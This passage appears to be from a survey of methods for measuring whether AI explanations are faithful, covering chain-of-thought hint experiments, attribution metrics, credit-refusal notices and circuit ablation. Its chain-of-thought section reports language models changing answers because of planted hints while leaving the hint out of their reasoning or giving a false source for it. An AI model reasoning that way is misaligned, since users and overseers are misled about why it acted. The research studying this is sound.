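Faithfulness is especially hard to judge when a language model explains itself, because its explanations are so plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They also argue that these explanations may not be faithful, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that answer, and because asking for an explanation can change the answer. Many researchers nonetheless treat a chain of thought as a way of interpreting the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers did so.

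The usual test is to plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as the statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

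The faithfulness rate is the fraction of switches that come with an acknowledgement. The design avoids the problem with human judgement because the researchers planted the hint themselves. However, a model may change its answer between runs anyway, and some of those changes will land on the hinted option by chance.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. By Young's account, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and these systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training that rewarded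 correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. Older models may have done even worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that non-reasoning models rarely mentioned the hint.

Planted hints are artificial, so we cannot use them to measure how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, though at relatively low rates.

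Young's own experiment covered 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. According to a Claude model that Young used as a judge, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of active parameters explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possibly changes to the model since then.

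A rougher count based on keywords found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap doesn't establish this, because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

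### The rate depends on the test

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to decide the cases where the search found nothing raised this to 82.6%. The Claude judge, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave the 69.7% above. The results of the last two varied greatly with the type of hint:

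| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model itself chose C before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question list C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under the Claude judge.

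Much of the disagreement comes from cases where the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor. The Claude judge counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. If faithfulness means that the explanation's claims are true, the judge's reading is better. The model chose a different answer until the professor was mentioned, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Neither classifier can check this, though, because both read only the text.

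### Leaving a cause out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. The distinction is sound, as it was in reply to Rudin, but an incomplete explanation is still false if it is presented as complete. If the applicant's postcode also counted against her, the bank can truthfully tell her that late payments did, but not that they were the whole reason. A chain of thought that derives B from the chemistry and doesn't mention the hint usually reads as if the chemistry were the whole reason for the answer.

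Zaman and Srivastava offer two main kinds of evidence. They first sampled up to 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would mention the hint. If $c$ of $n$ hint-following answers mention it, this chance is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it with the professor hint, the chance that at least one answer mentioned the hint came close to 90% at 16 answers. With hints hidden in metadata, extra answers made little difference to any of the three smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because more attempts would not help if the model were unfaithful. But random mentions could also produce the rise. A model that mentions the hint in a random 13% of its answers would reach 89% at 16 answers, while one that mentions it in 0.5% would still be below 8%.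 The higher chance over 16 answers also doesn't help a person who asks once and sees only one answer.

Their other evidence is stronger. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the chain of thought it produces, and $c_h$ a chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. They paste $c_h$ after the unhinted question and measure how much the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer rises:

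$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,\right]$$

For the professor hint, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three smaller models on every task. So the text carried part of the hint's influence and wasn't just added after the answer was settled. The language model they used to spot mentions of the hint was poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall, but they repeated two other faithfulness tests on cases with no hint words and reached the same conclusions. Still, a text can carry an influence without describing it truthfully. A slanted argument for B may well push the model towards B without mentioning the professor.

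Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show how badly a measure of causal influence can serve as a measure of faithfulness. They examined a score that removes each of the $T$ steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer $a^*$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a^* \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a^* \mid \text{all steps except } i)\right|$$

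A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. But in comparisons between a chain of thought that human annotators had labelled faithful and one they had labelled unfaithful, the faithful one scored higher only about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. One suggested explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a rationalisation depends on its exact wording.

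Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to the human labels, and 69% of the reasoning labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers, so the annotators may have labelled some reasoning unfaithful because it was bad. This can't fully explain the reversal, because Angdembay and colleagues also found it in cases that they labelled by planting hints.

### Explanations that predict the model

Another approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The predictor then guesses the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is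 the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An increase in accuracy from 80% to 86% would be a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is some evidence that a model has some special access to its own reasoning.

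However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This test avoids the problem in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example, because the predictor has to guess what the model will do, not what is correct. But it measures only behavioural faithfulness, not whether the explanation describes the model's steps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found, with both people and language models as predictors, that how much an explanation helps also depends on which related questions are chosen and who does the predicting.

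### Reasoning that the model needs

A chain of thought can help a model produce its answer, unlike a justification written afterwards, and some problems are too hard for the model to solve without one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that such reasoning deserves more trust. It points out that the hints in the Anthropic experiments were trivial. A model can tell which option a professor prefers without writing out any reasoning, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain of thought.

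METR therefore made the clues harder. The researchers chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. For each clue, they estimated how often the model could work it out without writing a chain of thought. They examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without one. A model plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three of those runs.

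That result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a chain of thought passes if it either shows every major step or acknowledges the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This chain of thought shows the arithmetic but gives a false source for it, so it passes under METR's relaxed definition. It fails under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. Under the strict definition, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

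METR's experiment therefore gives more reason to trust the steps of a long calculation than a model's account of where those steps came from. For example, a language model that scored loan applicants would probably have to write out a ten-step repayment schedule to get it right, but it could lower an applicant's score because of her name without mentioning this.

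## Measuring faithfulness when an explanation scores the inputs

Feature attributions and rationales are easier to test than explanations a model writes in prose, because they concern inputs that a researcher can change. Researchers usually change some inputs, run the network again and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Many measures use this method, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

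### Three measures

Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for an input $x$, such as the bank's credit score or the probability of a predicted label. An attribution gives each input $i$ a number $\phi_i$. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat these numbers as predictions about how the score will change, and define infidelity as their average squared error:

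$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \big[s(x) - s(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a list of changes, one per input, which the tester draws at random from a chosen distribution. The input after those changes is $x - I$. The sum is the change in score that the attribution predicts, the square bracket holds the actual change, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages over the draws. Lower infidelity is better. Suppose an attribution gives late payments a value of −9, meaning that each one lowers the applicant's score by 9 points. Removing her two late payments should then raise her score by 18 points. If it rises from 40 to 55, the prediction is off by 3 points and this draw contributes $3^2 = 9$ to the average.

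Which method does best depends largely on the distribution of changes. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some distribution. The gradient is the best attribution for tiny changes to one input at a time. Occlusion, which scores each input by how far the output falls without it, is best for changes that set one input at a time to zero. A test that uses the second distribution therefore favors occlusion, and its result doesn't show that occlusion is more faithful than the gradient.

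DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for rationales in text:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

$R$ is the set of words in the rationale, $x_R$ is the text with only those words left, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without them. The score $s$ is the probability of the label the model predicted for the full text. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because the model gives that label nearly the same probability when it sees only the rationale. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because the probability falls when the rationale is removed. If a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, 85% confident given only the rationale and 30% confident without it, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60.

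A rationale that contains the whole text has a sufficiency score of zero, so these measures are informative only when the rationale's length is limited. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues took the top-scoring words up to the average length of the passages that people had marked in each data set. They also averaged results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

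### Two inputs, opposite verdicts

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is present and 0 otherwise, like the earlier network that rejected applicants for either late payments or a high debt ratio. Both inputs are present, and a rationale names only the first. Keeping only that input leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. Deleting it also leaves the output at 1, because the second input is still present, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst possible result.

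If the model instead outputs 1 only when both inputs are present, either input alone gives an output of 0. The same rationale then gets the worst possible sufficiency and perfect comprehensiveness.

| Model | Sufficiency of naming one input (low is good) | Comprehensiveness of naming one input (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 0 | 0 |
| Both inputs are required | 1 | 1 |

Each verdict is partly right, because "the first input is important" could mean that the input is enough to produce the output or that it is necessary for the output. The input is enough but not necessary in one model, and necessary but not enough in the other.

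Infidelity favors different attributions again. If the tester deletes one input at a time, the attribution with zero infidelity for the either-input model is $(0, 0)$, because no single deletion changes the output. In the both-inputs model, each deletion lowers the output by the full point, so the best attribution is $(1, 1)$, which adds up to two even though the score is one. If the tester also deletes both inputs together, as often as each single input, the best attributions become $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ for the either-input model and $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ for the both-inputs model. Neither has zero infidelity, because a sum of separate credits cannot represent "either" or "both".

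These conflicts also occur on real data. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradients with attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each word. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven data sets but worse sufficiency on five, where the margins were small. For film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness against 0.129 for attention weights, and 0.112 against 0.097 on sufficiency, where lower is better. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a four-input model and three attributions, each of which scores best on a different one of the three measures. The model is an ordinary one, since adding an input never lowers its score.

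### Deletion and retraining

Covering the hospital's label on an X-ray leaves a blank patch that no training image contained. If the diagnosis then changes, the network may have relied on the label, or the patch itself may have caused the change.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this problem can be. Their network classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the original network failed mainly because the degraded photographs were unlike its training data.

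They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the method.

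The experiments covered 18 attribution methods and three image collections, with between 10% and 90% of the pixels replaced. The basic methods, including the plain gradient, were no better than a random ranking at finding informative pixels.

ROAR tests a retrained network, which Hooker and colleagues concede is a different model from the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels very probably mattered to the original too. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall. Suppose the pneumonia network relies on the printed label and an attribution correctly highlights it. After we remove the label from every image and retrain, the new network may learn to use the lungs and do almost as well. The correct explanation would then get a poor ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant inputs could keep accuracy from falling, and suggest deleting more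 and more of the pixels until it drops sharply. That can show that the images contain redundant clues, but not which of them the original network used.

ROAR became a popular benchmark anyway. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results, so a heat map's blurriness can affect its score. ROAR also scores a method over a whole data set and cannot score a single heat map, which is what a patient or a loan applicant would have.

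### Checking the measures

To check a measure directly, researchers would need explanations they already know to be right. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to generate images with known correct heat maps, but succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. They instead used a distinction from psychological testing, where a measure is valid if it measures what it should and reliable if it gives consistent results. A measure must be reliable to be valid, but reliability does not guarantee validity.

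One study compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on a single network trained to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The edge detector outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. The first measure deletes pixels from the most important to the least and averages the fall in the network's confidence, so a larger value is better. The second deletes the least important pixels first, so a smaller value is better. The third changes pixels one at a time and correlates the effects with the pixels' scores.

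To see whether a measure ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. The method with the best average may therefore do badly on a particular image. But one method might be better for frogs and another for ships, so low agreement doesn't prove that the measures are at fault.

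Their other findings count more strongly against the test. Filling the deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method ranked first. Deleting the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking. The edge detector then came out among the best, because it gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting those over with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

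Scores from the two orders of deletion were also correlated across images, at 0.77 for heat maps from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. On images where deleting the "important" pixels did the most damage, which suggests a faithful heat map, deleting the "unimportant" ones also tended to do the most damage, which suggests an unfaithful one. This is probably because both scores depend partly on how easily the network loses confidence in a given image. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one data set, so they conclude only that such measures can be unreliable, and they advise users to run the same checks on their own models.

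Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, give an example in which the gradient ranks first of three explanation methods on one faithfulness measure and last on another. Their tool, MetaQuantus, runs two tests on such measures. The first checks that a measure's result barely changes after a small change that doesn't affect the model's prediction. The second checks that the result changes a lot after a disruptive change, such as randomising the model. A measure that returned random numbers would fail the first test, and one that always returned 0.7 would fail the second. Hedström and colleagues accept that a measure could pass both tests while consistently tracking the wrong property.

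### An explainer trained on its own exam

A high score on a faithfulness measure is weaker evidence when the method was trained using that measure. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train one network to explain another by producing attributions. They collect attributions from existing methods, discard those that do poorly on any of ten faithfulness measures, and train the explaining network to imitate the rest. They then train it to increase the correlation between the summed scores of a group of inputs and the effect of deleting that group, a correlation that four of the ten measures calculate. They evaluate the explaining network on the same ten measures, and its average rank is first or joint first in all 12 of their tasks.

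This shows that a network can learn to score well on these measures. It is weak evidence of faithfulness, because any flaw the measures share, such as their reliance on unnatural inputs, affects the training and then inflates the score. The older methods in the comparison were not trained this way. A fairer test would be to plant a known cause, like the printed label on the X-rays, and check whether the explainer finds it.

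Guo and colleagues also say that their theory supplies a substitute for the missing right answers. Their proof assumes that some attribution achieves the best possible correlation for every choice of deletions, but no attribution does so for the either-input model. If we delete nothing, then the first input, then both, the effects are 0, 0 and 1, while the summed attributions are 0, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. These correlate perfectly only if $\phi_1$ is zero and $\phi_2$ is positive. If we start with the second input instead, $\phi_2$ must be zero and $\phi_1$ positive, so no attribution can correlate perfectly in both cases.

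The explainer also poses a practical risk because, once trained, it uses only the input and never queries the model. If the bank updated its network, the explainer would keep explaining the old one until somebody retrained it.

### What readers take an explanation to claim

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of the disagreement between measures isn't error. They write each measure in a common form with three parts:

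$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation. Each comparison $\omega$ pairs the original input $x$ with a changed input $x'$, and $\nu$ is the distribution from which the tester draws the comparisons. The assessment $\ell$ measures how well the model's response supports the explanation. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

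They add conditions to keep the parts separate. The tester may not use the model's responses to choose the comparisons, and the assessment may use only the scores $s(x)$ and $s(x')$. A better assessment may never lower the total, and the explanation has to enter somewhere. A measure counts as successfully rewritten only if the new version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original did. They rewrite eight measures in this way:

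| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of inputs, all the same size | Fall in score, paired with the group's summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Delete the rationale | Fall in score | Mean |
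| Area over the perturbation curve | Replace the top-ranked inputs, more at each step | Fall in score | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Disturb the top-ranked inputs at random | Size of the change in score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | New score minus original score | Mean |
| Insertion curve | Restore the top-ranked inputs to a blurred copy, more at each step | New score | Mean |
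| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Disturb the other inputs at random | Size of the change in score, with a minus sign | Mean |

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the attribution's numbers predict or track changes in the score. Comprehensiveness, the perturbation curve and the gap on important features test whether the output depends on the inputs the explanation picks out. The last three rows test whether those inputs are enough, or whether the other inputs make no difference.

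Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness differ because researchers share an incomplete concept and complete it differently, not because they hold rival concepts or measure one quantity with different errors. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A set of highlighted words is not by itself a definite claim, since a reader may take it to mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they suffice for it. On this view, specifying what an explanation is for completes the concept, and whether the explanation is faithful then has a definite answer.

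The two-input models support this argument well, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure them correctly and still give conflicting results. The eight rewritten measures support it less than they seem to. The common form covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores, which excludes ROAR and any test of the steps inside the model, so it could not have revealed a rival concept of faithfulness based on those steps. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and to tests of behaviour. Also, not every odd result comes from an unstated purpose. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, so it is hard to think of a purpose for which it would be a faithful explanation of that network.

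Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly conclude that the attribution methods themselves depend on choices, such as the reference input that stands for "nothing there". They ask researchers to report these choices along with the heat map. Differences in these choices are also one reason attribution methods give different results.

### The reasons for a refused loan

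American credit law shows how far a specific use can determine what an explanation must include. As Shanklin and colleagues describe the rules, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

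The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but says that a lender may, for example, name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants correct errors and improve their position. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, stated in 2022 that complex algorithms do not weaken the duty to give reasons. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the requirement remains.

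Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate such notices in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent. They compare the applicant with an approved reference profile and use Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. To calculate these values, they switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, record how much the score changes at each step, and average the changes for each factor over all possible orders. The notice lists the $k$ factors with the largest contributions.

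Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is the same as choosing the notice with the highest value of

$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x_{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

$N$ is the set of factors that the notice names, and $D$ is a random group of factors that the tester sets to their reference values. The score $s$ is the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of default. A notice does well if $s$ falls most when $D$ contains many of the factors in $N$. If there are $m$ factors, the tester draws each group with probability proportional to $1/\big[\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)\big]$. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three is twice as likely as each pair.

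The legal setting helps to guide the choice of reference. Nair and colleagues illustrate their method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the bank refused this applicant when it would have approved a slightly better one. Suppose an applicant's accounts are eight years old, while most people at the pass mark have accounts about seven years old and the 75th percentile is fifteen years. Using the 75th-percentile profile could make account age a principal reason for her refusal, even though her accounts are older than those of most people who barely pass.

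The setting does not determine how to treat factors that work together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (overdue payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction from correcting it alone |
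|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so a notice that gives two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would help the applicant more than correcting either listed one. If her utilisation figure was misreported, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

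A notice that named the factors with the largest individual effects would list credit history and utilisation. Correcting both removes only 4, because correcting either one already removes the same 4, while correcting delinquency and inquiries removes 5.5. The best pair to correct is delinquency with either of the interacting factors, which removes 7, and comprehensiveness on the log-odds scale ranks that pair first. Sufficiency ranks the bank's original pair first, because delinquency and inquiries on their own retain more of the total of 9.5 than any other two factors do.

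Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule either. They point out that individual effects would give neither of two factors any credit if either one were enough to trigger a penalty. Shapley values split the penalty equally whether one factor is enough or both are needed, so an applicant who sees two equal values can't tell whether she has to fix one or both. The rules require the principal reasons but don't specify how to divide a joint effect, so a lender could pick whichever measure produces the notice it is most comfortable with. A lender could avoid the suspicion that it did this by choosing and publishing its measure before it sees the results.

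### An input that says nothing about the answer

A reader can still draw a false conclusion from an attribution that is entirely faithful. Suppose a company weighs its loaded trucks and looks up their empty weights to estimate the cargo. Let $y$ be the weight of the cargo and $d$ the empty weight of the truck, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The model's inputs are

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

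and the model $x_1 - x_2$ gives the cargo exactly. The attribution $(1, -1)$ predicts every change in the model's output, so its infidelity is zero for any distribution of changes. The model really does use the empty weight, yet the empty weight alone says nothing about the cargo. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It improves the estimate by cancelling an unwanted part of another input.

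Someone who sees the −1 might conclude that heavier trucks carry less cargo, which is false. In medicine, if a network gave a blood marker a strongly negative score, the same mistake could lead researchers to waste money looking for a protective effect, even though the network used the marker only to correct another measurement.

The problem remains even when the inputs are kept natural. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to treat a missing input when calculating Shapley values. One replaces it with a reference value, and the other averages over realistic cases that match the known inputs. For example, a truck may be 2 tonnes heavier than average and carry 1 tonne more cargo than average. If the reference is the average truck and load, the loaded weight gets +3 and the empty weight gets −2. Averaging over realistic cases instead gives +1.25 and −0.25, assuming that cargo and truck weights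 follow bell curves of equal width, so the empty weight is still scored as reducing the cargo.

Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with this structure. Four of the 16 inputs carried a signal, and all 16 contained a shared disturbance and some noise. As the worst possible ranking, they placed the 12 inputs without a signal first. Deleting those inputs soon damaged a linear model that they did not retrain, but a retrained model lost nothing until the four informative inputs began to go. They concluded that retraining gives the right verdict. However, if $a_i$ is the strength of the signal in input $i$ and $b_i$ the strength of the disturbance, the best linear weights for these data are proportional to

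$$a_i - b_i\,\frac{a \cdot b}{|b|^2 + 0.01}$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products $a_i b_i$ and $|b|^2$ is the sum of the squares $b_i^2$. For an input without a signal, $a_i$ is zero but the weight generally is not. The original model used those 12 inputs to cancel the disturbance, so the damage from deleting them was real evidence about that model. The retrained model found another way to cancel it. ROAR's verdict was therefore right about which inputs the task needs, which is a different question from which inputs the first model used.

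*Explainable AI needs formalization*, a 2026 article by Stefan Haufe and colleagues cited by Shanklin and colleagues, argues that researchers should formally specify what an explanation is meant to achieve. For the trucks, "which inputs does the model use?" and "which inputs carry information about the cargo by themselves?" have different correct answers, so a single heat map cannot be correct for both.

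A faithful attribution supports a conclusion about how much the model's output would change if one input changed by a given amount and the others stayed the same. It supports this only for the kinds of change that the tester tried. A reader also needs data about the outcome to conclude that the input is related to it, and evidence about cause and effect in the world to conclude that changing the input would change the outcome. If the bank's notice faithfully names high utilisation, the applicant can expect a better score when she lowers it, at least if her other details stay the same, but the notice is not evidence that lowering it will make her more likely to repay.

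## Measuring faithfulness when an explanation describes the internal mechanism

Changing an applicant's debt ratio and running the bank's network again can show that her score depends on the ratio, but not which steps inside the network connect the ratio to the score. Researchers test claims about those steps by changing values inside the network while it runs. As with deleted inputs, the result depends on what they substitute for the value they remove. A new problem is that other parts of the network may compensate for the removed value.

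### Ablation and activation patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A researcher can use activation patching on this prompt as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)
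2. Run the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names and save its activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the value saved from the other run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has changed.

If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the model depended on the component for information about the names. If the preference doesn't change, either the component didn't matter or another part of the model compensated for its loss.

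Ablation is the same operation, but the replacement is meant to delete information. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero can delete too much. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.1 for applicants with late payments and 4.9 for everyone else. Only the difference of 0.2 carries information about late payments, but setting the neuron to zero also removes a baseline of about 5 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps this baseline by replacing the activation with its average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation, another name for patching in a value from a different input, also keeps it.

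Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the original's template but had three different names. This removed the information about which name occurs twice but kept the grammar. Averaging over ordinary prompts would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name.

Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component. Researchers can instead ablate an edge, the connection from one component to another, so that only the receiving component gets the replacement. Path patching, Wang and colleagues' version of this method, replaces the value only along chosen paths, so it can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

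### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues test a circuit $C$ by ablating everything outside it. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference that remains, and $F(M)$ the average for the whole model. The circuit is faithful if

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \approx 1$$

It is complete if circuit and model still behave alike after the same parts have gone from both. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

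$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. Finally, the circuit is minimal if every component $v$ matters in some such test. For each $v$ there should be a set $K$ of other circuit components for which the following is large:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

Faithfulness is not enough. Suppose late payments lower an applicant's score at the bank by 20 points, and let $F$ be the size of this effect. Component D detects late payments, and component A passes D's signal on to the score. Component B can pass on the same signal slightly less well, but does so only when A is inactive. An engineer who has never seen B active proposes the circuit {D, A}. Ablating B changes nothing, so the circuit is 100% faithful.

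| Removed from both | Circuit {D, A} | Whole network | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| D and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A alone shows that the circuit is missing a component. The circuit stops working, but the network still takes off 18 points, so the incompleteness is 90% of the original effect. Once we add B, the circuit matches the network whatever we remove. Removing B alone leaves the effect at 20, but removing it after A lowers the effect from 18 to 0. The minimality test lets us remove other components first because B would otherwise look useless.

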